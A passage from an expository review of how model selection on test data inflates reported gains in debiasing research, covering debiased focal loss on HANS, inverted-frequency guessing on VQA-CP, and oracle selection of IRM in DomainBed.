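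Other blind rules could split the gain differently. Choosing the row in the table with the highest MNLI accuracy would select ordinary training, so the blind-selection gain would be zero. The one-point rule from the previous section would keep $\gamma = 2$, which lowers MNLI accuracy by 0.6 points, and reject $\gamma = 3$, which lowers it by 1.8, so it agrees with the default here. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say that the default works well in practice and that they did not tune it further, but they don't say which data first showed that it works well. They do say that, apart from the sweep, they kept all out-of-domain data out of these experiments.

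Tuning had a larger effect on the comparison with a competing method. The paper reports that debiased focal loss leads Clark and colleagues by 2.8 points, measured against the 69.19% they obtained with reweighting. At the default $\gamma$, the lead is 0.07 points, so practically all of the reported lead comes from tuning debiased focal loss on the test set. The stated purpose of the sweep was a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues, who had tuned on HANS, but reweighting had no setting to tune.

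The average also combines a 23-point gain on the non-entailed half of HANS with an 8-point loss on the entailed half. In the paper's results, ordinary training averages 98.4% on entailed pairs and 25.4% on non-entailed pairs across the three heuristics. Debiased focal loss at the default setting averages 90.0% and 48.5%. The debiased model is therefore better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but also less likely to answer "entailment".

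### Debiasing against one cue did not help with another

Besides word overlap, MNLI has a bias in the wording of its hypotheses. The words "no", "not" and "nobody" often appear in hypotheses that contradict the premise, so a model can do well without reading the premise. Researchers test for this bias with a "hard" subset of MNLI, made up of pairs that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong.

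Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with a bias-only model that was given only the hypothesis. On the hard subset, product of experts gained 1.7 points and debiased focal loss gained 1.4. On HANS, the two methods scored 1.5 and 1.2 points below ordinary training. Those drops are within the variation between runs, as ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but there is no sign of a benefit. Debiasing against word overlap instead raised accuracy on the hard subset by only 0.4 and 0.1 points. Using both bias-only models together recovered most of both gains.

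As in the invented example of biases A and B, the gain on the hard subset came with no protection against the word-overlap bias.

The best strength also depends on the target. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained models on SNLI, an older inference dataset, and tested them on twelve others. They argued that the datasets contain different amounts of the training bias, so they chose the strength separately for each one, usually on its development set, before scoring the model on its test set. Debiased focal loss gained between 0.7 and 1.7 points on ten of the datasets and nothing on the two MNLI sets, whose biases resemble those of SNLI. Because the strength was tuned separately for each dataset, these gains were obtained using information about the targets.

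### How the stopping point made a gain appear

In debiased focal loss, the weight on each pair comes from a bias-only model. The older focal loss has no such model and uses the main model's own probability for the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FL}} = -\big(1 - p_M(y)\big)^{\gamma} \log p_M(y)$$

Pairs that the model already answers correctly and confidently get less weight. The formula does not use word overlap, so a gain on HANS would be more relevant to a claim about unknown biases than a gain from a method built around the HANS heuristics.

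In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) appeared at first to find such a gain. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with six values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 10, five runs each. They used early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on MNLI's mismatched validation pairs. Ordinary training scored 52.2% on HANS and focal loss with $\gamma = 5$ scored 59.5%, a gain of 7.3 points. Debiased focal loss had gained almost exactly as much using a bias-only model.

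Without early stopping, the gain disappeared. Ordinary training scored 64.76% and the best focal loss, now at $\gamma = 0.5$, scored 65.22%. The 0.5-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.8 to 1.0 points). In both comparisons, $\gamma$ is the value that did best on HANS itself, so even 0.5 points is a generous estimate.

Removing early stopping raised the ordinary training baseline by 12.6 points on HANS, putting it more than 5 points above the best early-stopped result from tuned debiased focal loss. MNLI accuracy barely changed, at 83.8% with early stopping and 84.1% without. Most of the focal loss's apparent 7.3-point gain therefore came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

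Early stopping on MNLI data is a legitimate blind rule, but it made the comparison misleading because it stopped ordinary training after the model had learned most of what it needed for MNLI accuracy but before it had learned what HANS tests. Rajič and colleagues noticed that later checkpoints did better on the test sets, but felt their validation data could not justify using them. They concluded that focal loss alone is not a good way to fight shallow heuristics. A selection rule can be free of leakage and still favor one method, so a paper that reports a gain under one stopping rule should also show the baseline under others.

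The paper's results by label also show how a higher HANS score can come from a model that is no better at inference. These are the early-stopped models, averaged over the three heuristics:

| $\gamma$ | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 27.1 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 92.7 | 56.2 |

At $\gamma = 10$, the model scores 4 points higher than with ordinary training, yet it gets four out of five entailed pairs wrong. It has mostly switched from answering "entailment" to answering "non-entailment", and giving either answer every time would score 50%. The loss function helps explain why the model's answers change so easily. At $\gamma = 10$, a pair whose correct label has a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.0007, compared with 0.69 in ordinary training. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the model more confident,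 and a small shift in its probabilities can change its answer on many pairs at once. A researcher who tuned $\gamma$ on the overall HANS score might not notice this, which is a reason to report accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs separately.

Rajič and colleagues also trained on pairs from HANS's separate training set, and a relatively small number raised accuracy substantially. Adding 100 of them to MNLI's hundreds of thousands raised HANS accuracy under ordinary training from 52.2% to 60.8%, though with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. Adding 1,000 raised it to 94.2%. With the same 1,000 pairs, focal loss with $\gamma = 5$ reached only 67.6%. If a researcher may use HANS pairs at all, training on them is far more effective than using them to choose $\gamma$, but after either use the researcher can no longer claim that the bias was unknown.

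### Seeds and checkpoints

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with 100 random seeds. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the classifier added on top of BERT and the order of the training pairs. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI's matched validation pairs, but from 0% to 66.2% on one of the 30 kinds of HANS pair, in which the subject and object swap places ("The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor").

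One case out of 30 can change the overall HANS score by only about 2 points. But accuracy on the whole group of non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, which make up a sixth of HANS, ranged from 5% to 55% across runs, enough to move the overall score by more than 8 points. The other non-entailed groups varied less because nearly all the runs did badly on them.

These results suggest that choosing a seed could add nearly as much on HANS as choosing $\gamma$. Ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on HANS in the experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. The best of five such runs would be about 2.2 points above the average run, compared with 2.7 points from the sweep. MNLI accuracy helps little in finding the better seeds, since all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs fell within 1.2 points of one another on MNLI. Those runs also share one pretrained model, so they leave out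 variation from pretraining. For this reason, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT with different pretraining seeds, along with a statistical test that resamples both the seeds and the test items to estimate the uncertainty in a gain.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured the gain from using HANS only to choose a checkpoint. They fine-tuned BERT with ten seeds and saved checkpoints during training. They split HANS and several other challenge sets, keeping 80% of each for selection and 20% for the final score. For each challenge set, they compared the checkpoint that did best on MNLI's matched pairs with the one that did best on the 80% portion.

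| Test | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the challenge set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | +2.7 |
| Stress test of numerical reasoning | 41.1 | 48.2 | +7.1 |
| EQUATE, synthetic pairs | 41.3 | 47.6 | +6.3 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9 | 81.0 | +0.1 |

Oracle selection of a checkpoint on HANS adds 2.7 points without any debiasing method. This is as much as the sweep over $\gamma$ added, although the two gains may overlap. A paper that selects the debiased model's checkpoint on HANS but the baseline's on MNLI would report a gain of about 2.7 points even if the debiasing method had no effect.

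Target information helps most on tests where accuracy on ordinary validation sets is a poor guide to test accuracy. It adds almost nothing on SNLI-hard, a subset of an ordinary validation set, because a checkpoint that does well on MNLI also does well there. The tests where it makes a large difference consist of pairs that researchers generated from rules. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracies on the standard validation sets rise and fall together during training, with correlations above 0.95, but that most of the challenge sets follow them only weakly.

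Scoring on the held-out 20% removes most of the luck that comes from particular pairs, but not everything specific to HANS. Pairs from a single template share their structure and much of their vocabulary, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Zhou and colleagues found that the standard deviation of BERT's HANS score across seeds was 1.51 points, whereas it would have been 0.10 if each pair's result had varied independently. By that measure, the 30,000 pairs of HANS give about as stable a score as 130 independent ones would. Selecting checkpoints on the challenge set raised the average score but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged, at 1.51 points compared with 1.57.

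### Comparing the same method across papers

Several groups have tested the same two methods on HANS, and their results differ by more than the gain from tuning. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, ran product of experts to compare it with their own method. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran the published code of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues with six seeds.

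| Study | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4 | 67.9 | 69.2 ($\gamma = 1$) |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 | 69.2 | |
| Modarressi and colleagues | 62.9 | 63.6 | 66.1 |

The gain from product of experts ranges from 0.8 to 8.1 points. In the replication, the gain from debiased focal loss is 3.3 points instead of 7.4, with a standard deviation of nearly 3 points between runs. Modarressi and colleagues write that they often found large discrepancies between published results and what the code produced, so they report only their own reruns. The untuned gain of 7.4 points is therefore less certain than it appears in the original table. The 2.7 points from tuning add less uncertainty than the 4-point difference between the original result and the replication.

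Utama and colleagues avoided the tuning problem with confidence regularization, a method that has no strength setting to tune. It first trains an ordinary model, then trains a second copy to match the first one's predicted probabilities. The higher the probability a bias-only model gives the correct label for a pair, the more the method flattens the first model's probabilities, so the second copy learns to be less confident on that pair. Utama and colleagues present the lack of a strength setting as an advantage because most out-of-distribution test sets have no development set. HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1% while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. This 8-point gain is good evidence that debiasing against word overlap can work without tuning on HANS. It is still evidence about a known bias, because the bias-only model uses handmade features of word overlap.

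### What papers disclose about selection

Some papers state a blind selection rule. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) made several debiased versions of the training data and used development-set accuracy to choose which one to combine with product of experts. It reported a HANS gain of 5.3 points over product of experts on the original data. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) chose hyperparameters for new experiments by in-distribution validation accuracy. For experiments that repeated earlier ones, it used hyperparameters already known to work well, which is reasonable for a replication but can carry over leakage from the earlier experiments.

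Terminology can also hide leakage. The usual HANS test set is a file of 30,000 pairs labeled "validation". *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023), for example, properly uses it for final evaluation. A paper that describes tuning on "the HANS validation set" may therefore have tuned on the test set.

Many papers don't say how they chose their settings. Modarressi and colleagues tried six values of one hyperparameter and four of another for their own method, without stating which data they used to choose among them. A more recent paper, *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't say how its settings were chosen either. Its method finds the three words that most influence a model's prediction, masks them on pairs that look easy to solve by shortcut, and penalizes the model if its prediction changes. The method needs no list of biases, and the paper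 presents it as a way to rely less on human knowledge of the biases. This makes the choice of settings matter more than it did for methods that start from the HANS heuristics.

DBR's penalty has a strength setting $\lambda$, which is 1.5 for MNLI and 3 for a fact-checking dataset. The paper reports these values, the number of masked words and the 12 passes over the training data, but not which data were used to choose them. For the fact-checking task, it mentions a development set for evaluating and tuning the model. DBR scores 68.6% on HANS, against 62.4% for ordinary BERT, with no loss on MNLI. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds or the spread between runs. It concludes that DBR beats all the other debiasing methods on HANS, but its own table lists one at 68.7% and another at 68.6%. Differences that small mean little on a test where the seed alone can move the score by several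 points.

The 6.2-point gain over ordinary BERT is too large to be explained by tuning alone, which typically added 2 or 3 points in the other HANS experiments. But Li, Tang and colleagues don't report whether they chose $\lambda$ on MNLI or HANS. If they used MNLI, the result is evidence that the method can reduce a bias it had no information about, but if they used HANS, it supports only the claim that the method can reduce a bias it was tuned against.

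## How could random guessing beat trained models on part of a visual question benchmark?

Tuning on the HANS test set typically added 2 or 3 points to a gain. The effect can be much larger in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about an image. In the main benchmark for language bias in VQA, the usual answers in the training data are mostly wrong in the test data. A model can therefore do well on some questions by reversing what it learned, and a researcher who selects on the test set may pick such a model without realizing it.

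### How VQA-CP makes the usual answer wrong

VQA models can often guess the answer without the image. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, cite earlier counts from the first VQA dataset, where the right answer was "tennis" for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" and "yes" for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". A model that learns these frequencies will also do well on test questions from the same source.

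In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged existing VQA data into VQA-CP (short for "changing priors") to expose such guessing. They grouped questions that shared both a question type (the first few words) and a correct answer. For example, all the "What color is the" questions answered "white" formed one group. They put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, while making sure that most words and answers in the test set also appeared in training. The second version, VQA-CP v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

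A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.1% on the original VQA v2 data and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2, where it would score zero if annotators never disagreed about the right answer. Trained models also did much worse on VQA-CP v2. SAN, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%.

Yes/no questions have only two possible answers, so if "no" is the usual answer to "Is there a" questions in training, "yes" must be the usual answer in the test. A model can then be right most of the time by giving the answer that was less common in training.

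### Three practices that hid the problem

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, criticized three common practices in work on VQA-CP.

1. Most methods relied on knowledge of how Agrawal and colleagues had built the split. Some used the question's first words directly, and one even used the question-type annotations from which the split was made.
2. Almost all researchers selected models on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set.
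3. Researchers usually checked ordinary performance only after retraining on VQA v2, so the model they checked was not the one they had tested on VQA-CP.

Retraining matters because VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers. "Yes" and "no" are therefore about equally common in its training data, so a method that works by reversing answer frequencies has little imbalance to reverse.

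### Guessing from inverted frequencies

To show how much these practices could hide, Teney and colleagues tested deliberately useless methods. They held out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions to measure the same model's in-distribution accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy. "Other" questions are those whose answer is not "yes," "no," or a number.

| Method | In-distribution | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
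|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess by training frequency | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Guess by inverted frequency | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary trained model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Trained model, top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Random-image regularizer, $\lambda = 5$ | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| Random-image regularizer, $\lambda = 12$ | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

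The inverted guess ignores the image and all but the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer went with those words in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to that count. If 900 training questions starting with "Is there a" had the answer "no" and 100 had "yes", it would answer "yes" to such questions 90% of the time.

This method scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, while the best published methods in the comparison scored 72.78% and 31.12%. But it almost never guessed right on "other" questions, where it had about 1,100 answers to choose from, so its overall score was 31.81%, below that of the ordinary trained model.

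Masking, an equally crude method, blocks a trained model's top answer and uses its second choice instead. On a yes/no question this usually reverses the answer, which raised accuracy on these questions from 42.98% to 82.44%. The model's overall test score rose by 1.8 points, even though its in-distribution accuracy fell by more than half, from 64.73% to 30.90%.

Retraining on VQA v2 makes the inversion trick hard to detect. On held-out VQA-CP questions, the inverted guess is 15 points worse than the plain guess on yes/no questions (55.36% against 70.10%). After both methods are retrained by counting answers in VQA v2, the difference on VQA v2 is only 1.4 points.

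### How tuning one setting finds the same trick

The random-image regularizer resembles real debiasing methods. It trains the model on each question twice, once with the right image and once with an image taken from another question. With $q$ for the question, $v$ for its image, $\tilde v$ for the random image and $a$ for the correct answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}(q, v, a) + \lambda\, p(a \mid q, \tilde v)$$

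where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $p(a \mid q, \tilde v)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer when it sees the wrong image. The idea is that a model shouldn't be able to find the answer without the right image.

However, the penalty is lowest when the model gives the correct answer zero probability, not when it is unsure. In training, the correct answer is usually the common one for that question type. A large $\lambda$ can therefore teach the model to treat the question's first words as evidence against the common answer. This produces the same inverted guess, even though the formula has no explicit inversion step and doesn't use the test set.

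The size of this effect depends on $\lambda$. Overall test accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 12$, while accuracy on "other" questions was highest at $\lambda = 5$. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 12 increased overall test accuracy by 4.2 points but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 5.0 points and accuracy on "other" questions by 1.8. The whole improvement came from yes/no and number questions, where guessing works.

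Compared with the ordinary model, the regularizer at $\lambda = 12$ gains 16.6 points overall on the test but only 0.25 on "other" questions. It loses 10.5 points in-distribution. A researcher who retrained on VQA v2 would see a loss of only 2.7 points and might conclude that the method does little harm in-distribution.

Selecting a checkpoint on the test set can have a similar effect. The ordinary model scores 42.98% on yes/no questions, worse than a coin toss, because it learned answer frequencies in training that are wrong for the test set. Teney and colleagues point out that a model may therefore score best before training or early in it. Selecting on test accuracy can then favor a checkpoint simply because it has learned less.

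This can happen without anyone intending it. The researcher tries several settings and, as usual, keeps the one that scores best. Here, that setting is the one that most fully reverses the training frequencies.

Choosing settings on the test set is riskier when the training and test distributions oppose each other. If they are alike, the setting that works best on one will work nearly as well on the other, so any gain from selecting on the test set is mostly luck. On VQA-CP, doing better on one can mean doing worse on the other. Across Grand and Belinkov's runs on the first version of VQA-CP, higher test scores were associated with lower scores on held-out training questions, though they found no significant relation on the second version.

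Luck explains almost none of the 16.6-point gain. With 220,000 test questions, the standard error of an overall score is about 0.1 points, so fresh questions from the same split would show about the same gain. Nearly all of the inflation comes from target information. Reward model tests can be exploited in the same way. On a test where the longer answer in each pair is always worse, a model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100%.

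The "other" questions give a better idea of what the regularizer can do. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on those questions alone, the best setting was $\lambda = 4$, which gained 1.99 points on the test and lost 2.25 in-distribution. The blind rule used earlier, which takes the strongest setting that loses at most one point in-distribution, would choose $\lambda = 1$ and gain 0.64 points. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Teney and colleagues followed the common practice of reporting the epoch with the best test score. They also didn't report the spread between runs, and one NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) asked for a measure of statistical significance. The missing spread matters for gains of a point or two but not for the jump from 43% to 82%.

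### The defence that no validation data existed

Grand and Belinkov used adversarial regularization, which trains the VQA model against a second network that tries to predict the answer from the question alone. They selected models on the test set, explaining that they had considered two ways of getting validation data and saw problems with both.

They held out 10% of the training data and used it to decide when to stop training. But scores on this data did not predict test scores, and using them to choose the debiasing strength would have favored settings that were too weak. They decided against taking validation questions from the test set because that would reveal the test distribution, make their results incomparable with earlier ones and complicate the set-up. An official third split would also have been hard to make, since answers to a yes/no question can be skewed only toward yes or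 toward no. They therefore selected settings on the test set, as earlier work had, published results for a wide range of settings, and asked for a standard validation set.

Their gain depended heavily on the search. On VQA-CP v2, no penalty strength they tried beat the ordinary model until they also introduced the penalty gradually. They tested 28 schedules, and the best one turned a loss of 2.5 points into a gain of 3.5. In-distribution accuracy was still almost 11 points below the ordinary model's.

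Teney and colleagues replied that the benchmark is supposed to simulate an unknown test distribution, so selecting on the test set defeats its purpose. They also noted that other researchers had tuned their settings on held-out training data, even though scores on that data could not predict test performance.

The reply is right about what the scores can support. Grand and Belinkov had no data that would identify the best strength without revealing the bias, but anyone who faces an unknown bias lacks such data too. Their reason for not taking validation questions from the test set is also weak, because selecting on the whole test set reveals at least as much about the bias. Still, publishing the full range of results lets readers see how much the gain depends on the chosen setting.

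### What later VQA work adopted

Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, focusing on "other" questions, and tuning baselines as carefully as new methods. They also wanted future benchmarks to include several types of shift and more than one summary score. New benchmarks adopted much of this advice.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which keeps an existing training set unchanged, so models don't need retraining. It scores each model separately on answers that are common in their context, such as a red rose, and answers that are rare, such as a blue one. Methods ranked very differently than they had on VQA-CP. A debiasing method from Clark and colleagues scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, well above the undebiased model, but 32.2% on rare answers in GQA-OOD, where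 the undebiased model scored 42.1%.

GQA-OOD also has a validation set with the same kind of shift as its test set. This meets Grand and Belinkov's request, but it still gives researchers information about the test bias. Si, Meng and colleagues argued in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) that researchers should select models using only in-distribution data. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, has nine shifted test sets for different shortcuts, based on question types, keywords, objects in the image and combinations of these. The same model is also tested on an ordinary test set.

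Si and colleagues also measured the effect of checkpoint selection directly. They compared an ordinary model with SSL, a debiasing method that trains on mismatched questions and images, varying only the data used to choose the checkpoint. The scores are averages over the nine shifted test sets and four seeds.

| Data used to choose the checkpoint | Ordinary model | SSL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
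| Shifted test sets | 47.08 | 47.32 | +0.24 |
| Separate shifted validation sets | 46.96 | 47.22 | +0.26 |
| In-distribution validation set | 46.80 | 45.62 | −1.18 |

SSL beats the ordinary model only when the researcher can see shifted data. Using separate validation questions instead of the test set makes almost no difference, because they contain the same information about the shift. SSL led by 16 points on VQA-CP v2 when selection used the test set.

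Papers that propose new methods have changed less. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, add GQA-OOD as a benchmark and discuss their method's loss of accuracy on VQA v2, which they say many papers avoid showing. But they still compare VQA-CP test scores with scores on VQA v2. They also tried seven values of a loss weight between 0 and 1,000 and called 5 the best, at 59.98% accuracy on VQA-CP v2. The same figure appears among their test scores, and they name no separate validation set.

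Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, likewise report VQA-CP test scores and separate experiments on the original VQA datasets. They stopped training when performance no longer improved, but they don't say which data they used to measure it. Their results table lists the random-image regularizer at $\lambda = 12$ as an ordinary competing method, although Teney and colleagues had introduced it to show what was wrong with the benchmark. Their model scores 42.66% on number questions, below the 49.30% from inverted guessing.

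## What did domain generalization studies find when they controlled model selection?

Grand and Belinkov selected models on the VQA-CP test set because they had no better data for choosing a debiasing strength. Researchers in domain generalization have the same problem, and a large study in that field measured how much the choice of selection data changes the results.

In domain generalization, a researcher trains a model on data from several sources, called domains, and tests it on a domain not used in training. For example, a model might learn to recognize animals in photos, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches. The researcher knows which domain each training example comes from, but has no data from the test domain, not even unlabeled images. Every method must therefore assume that some relationship between images and labels stays the same across domains.

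### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software package for comparing domain generalization methods under identical conditions on seven image datasets. They complained that some earlier researchers didn't say how they had chosen hyperparameters, and so might have used test data to choose them.

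| Dataset | Task | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low or high handwritten digits | How color goes with the label |
| Rotated MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | Angle of rotation |
| VLCS | 5 kinds of object | Photo collection |
| PACS | 7 kinds of object | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch |
| Office-Home | 65 kinds of object | Art, clip art, product photo or ordinary photo |
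| Terra Incognita | 10 kinds of wild animal | Location of the camera |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | Six visual styles |

The first version compared ERM with eight methods designed to generalize better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn for testing, and drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for every method and test domain. They repeated the whole study twice with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so that their error estimates would include the variation from these random choices. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

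Each domain is split into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). If A, B and C are the training domains and D is the unseen one, the three selection rules work as follows.

1. Training-domain validation: train a model with each of the 20 settings on the large parts of A, B and C. Score it on the small parts of A, B and C pooled together, and keep the model with the highest accuracy.
2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: for each setting, train three models, each without one of the three domains. Score each model on the domain it missed and average the three scores. Retrain the setting with the best average on all three domains.
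3. Oracle selection: train as in training-domain validation, but score each model on the small part of D. To limit access to D, score only the final checkpoint for each setting, which makes 20 looks in all.

Training-domain validation is a form of in-distribution validation. Neither it nor leave-one-domain-out validation uses data from D. Reported accuracy is measured on the large part of D under every selection rule, so the oracle rule benefits little from luck with particular test images, though it can still benefit from a lucky seed.

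### Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

Selection mattered most on Colored MNIST. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used this dataset to illustrate the method it proposed, also called invariant risk minimization (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the exact procedure for building it. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so even a model that recognized every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the color agrees with the label for 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

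When the third domain is the unseen one, color predicts the label better than shape does in training but much worse in the test. A model that predicts from color scores about 85% on pooled validation images and 10% on the test, while a model that predicts from shape scores about 75% on both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a two-variable version of the problem and finds that ERM predicts from color whenever color and shape disagree.

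IRM tries to avoid this by looking for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. More precisely, it seeks a representation of the image for which a single final classifier is the best possible one in all of them. The practical version adds a penalty to ordinary training:

$$\sum_{e}\left[R^e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in training domain $e$, and $w$ multiplies all the model's scores. If making the model more or less confident would reduce its loss in a domain, the derivative is not zero and a penalty applies.

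A small calculation shows why this discourages the use of color. Suppose the two labels are coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and the loss is half the squared error. A model that uses only color should output $\pm 0.8$ in the 90% domain and $\pm 0.6$ in the 80% domain, so no single level of confidence suits both. With a compromise of $\pm 0.7$, its ordinary loss over the two domains is 0.51 and its penalty is $0.0098\lambda$. A model that uses only shape should output $\pm 0.5$ in both domains, so it has no penalty, but its ordinary loss is 0.75. The shape model therefore has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.5.

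IRM's formula uses domain labels but not color, so IRM is a natural candidate for a method that works against unknown biases. However, whether the trained model relies on color depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$, which the researcher has to choose.

### An advantage that requires the test domain

The first version of the DomainBed paper reports these accuracies on Colored MNIST. Each middle column shows accuracy when that domain was unseen.

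| Selection rule | Method | Color agrees 90% | Color agrees 80% | Color agrees 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

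IRM is 0.2 points behind ERM under training-domain validation but 11.7 points ahead under oracle selection. Almost all of this advantage comes from testing on the third domain, where IRM scores 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. ERM already does well when tested on either of the other two domains, because its training data then include the third domain, where color usually disagrees with the label, and one where it usually agrees. Color predicts almost nothing on average across these two, so ERM learns shape.

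Both methods were evaluated on the test domain 20 times, but IRM gained 18.4 points from this and ERM only 6.5. This asymmetry arises whenever a debiasing method has a strength setting and ERM does not. According to the published version of the paper, the search drew IRM's strength setting, $\lambda$, from between 0.1 and 100,000.

Training-domain validation cannot find the good values of $\lambda$, because a model that follows color beats one that follows shape by about ten points on pooled validation images. If one of the 20 IRM models has learned shape, training-domain validation will reject it. The one-point rule from the earlier invented example would also fail, because a researcher would need an allowance of about ten points to keep the shape model and would have no basis in the training data for choosing that number.

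### Which results survived the revision

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a larger rerun under the same title, with fourteen methods and 58,000 models. On Colored MNIST, IRM again had a large lead over ERM only under oracle selection. IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5% under training-domain validation. Under oracle selection they scored 67.7% and 57.8%, a lead of 9.9 points, compared with 11.7 in the earlier run.

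The averages over all seven datasets are less stable.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | IRM, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | IRM, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

In the first version, IRM trails ERM by a point under training-domain validation but leads slightly under oracle selection. In the published version, IRM trails under all three selection rules. Most of the change comes from DomainNet, where IRM's oracle score fell from 36.0% to 28.0%, with a standard error of about 5 points in the later run. IRM's oracle lead in the first version also depended on a single dataset, Colored MNIST, without which its average would be 1.8 points below ERM's.

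MMD, which tries to make the features of different domains follow the same distribution, had the highest oracle average in the first version, at 69.4%, half a point above ERM. It would also fall behind ERM without Colored MNIST. On that dataset's third domain, MMD scored 50.2%, which is about chance level but 20 points above ERM. A method can therefore lead an oracle ranking partly by reaching chance level on a task where ERM does worse than chance.

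Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded in both versions that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any selection rule. This is true for training-domain validation and oracle selection, but not for the published leave-one-domain-out results. There, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, beat ERM by 1.8 points (65.0% against 63.2%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

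They also compared ERM, chosen by training-domain validation, with results from earlier papers. ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy across four datasets, while the best earlier results on each dataset averaged 81.6%. ERM did this well partly because they used a larger network than many earlier papers did, which they estimate added 3.7 points. They acknowledge that the older methods might also improve with a better implementation. The comparison makes it hard to know how much of the older methods' published gains came from the methods themselves, though it doesn't prove that the methods are useless.

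### Why leaving a domain out chose badly

In the first version, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gave a lower average than training-domain validation for all nine methods, by between 2.1 and 5.2 points. This happened even though it seems well suited to the problem, since it tests models on a domain they weren't trained on. For ERM the difference was 3.2 points, about 2.5 of which came from Colored MNIST.

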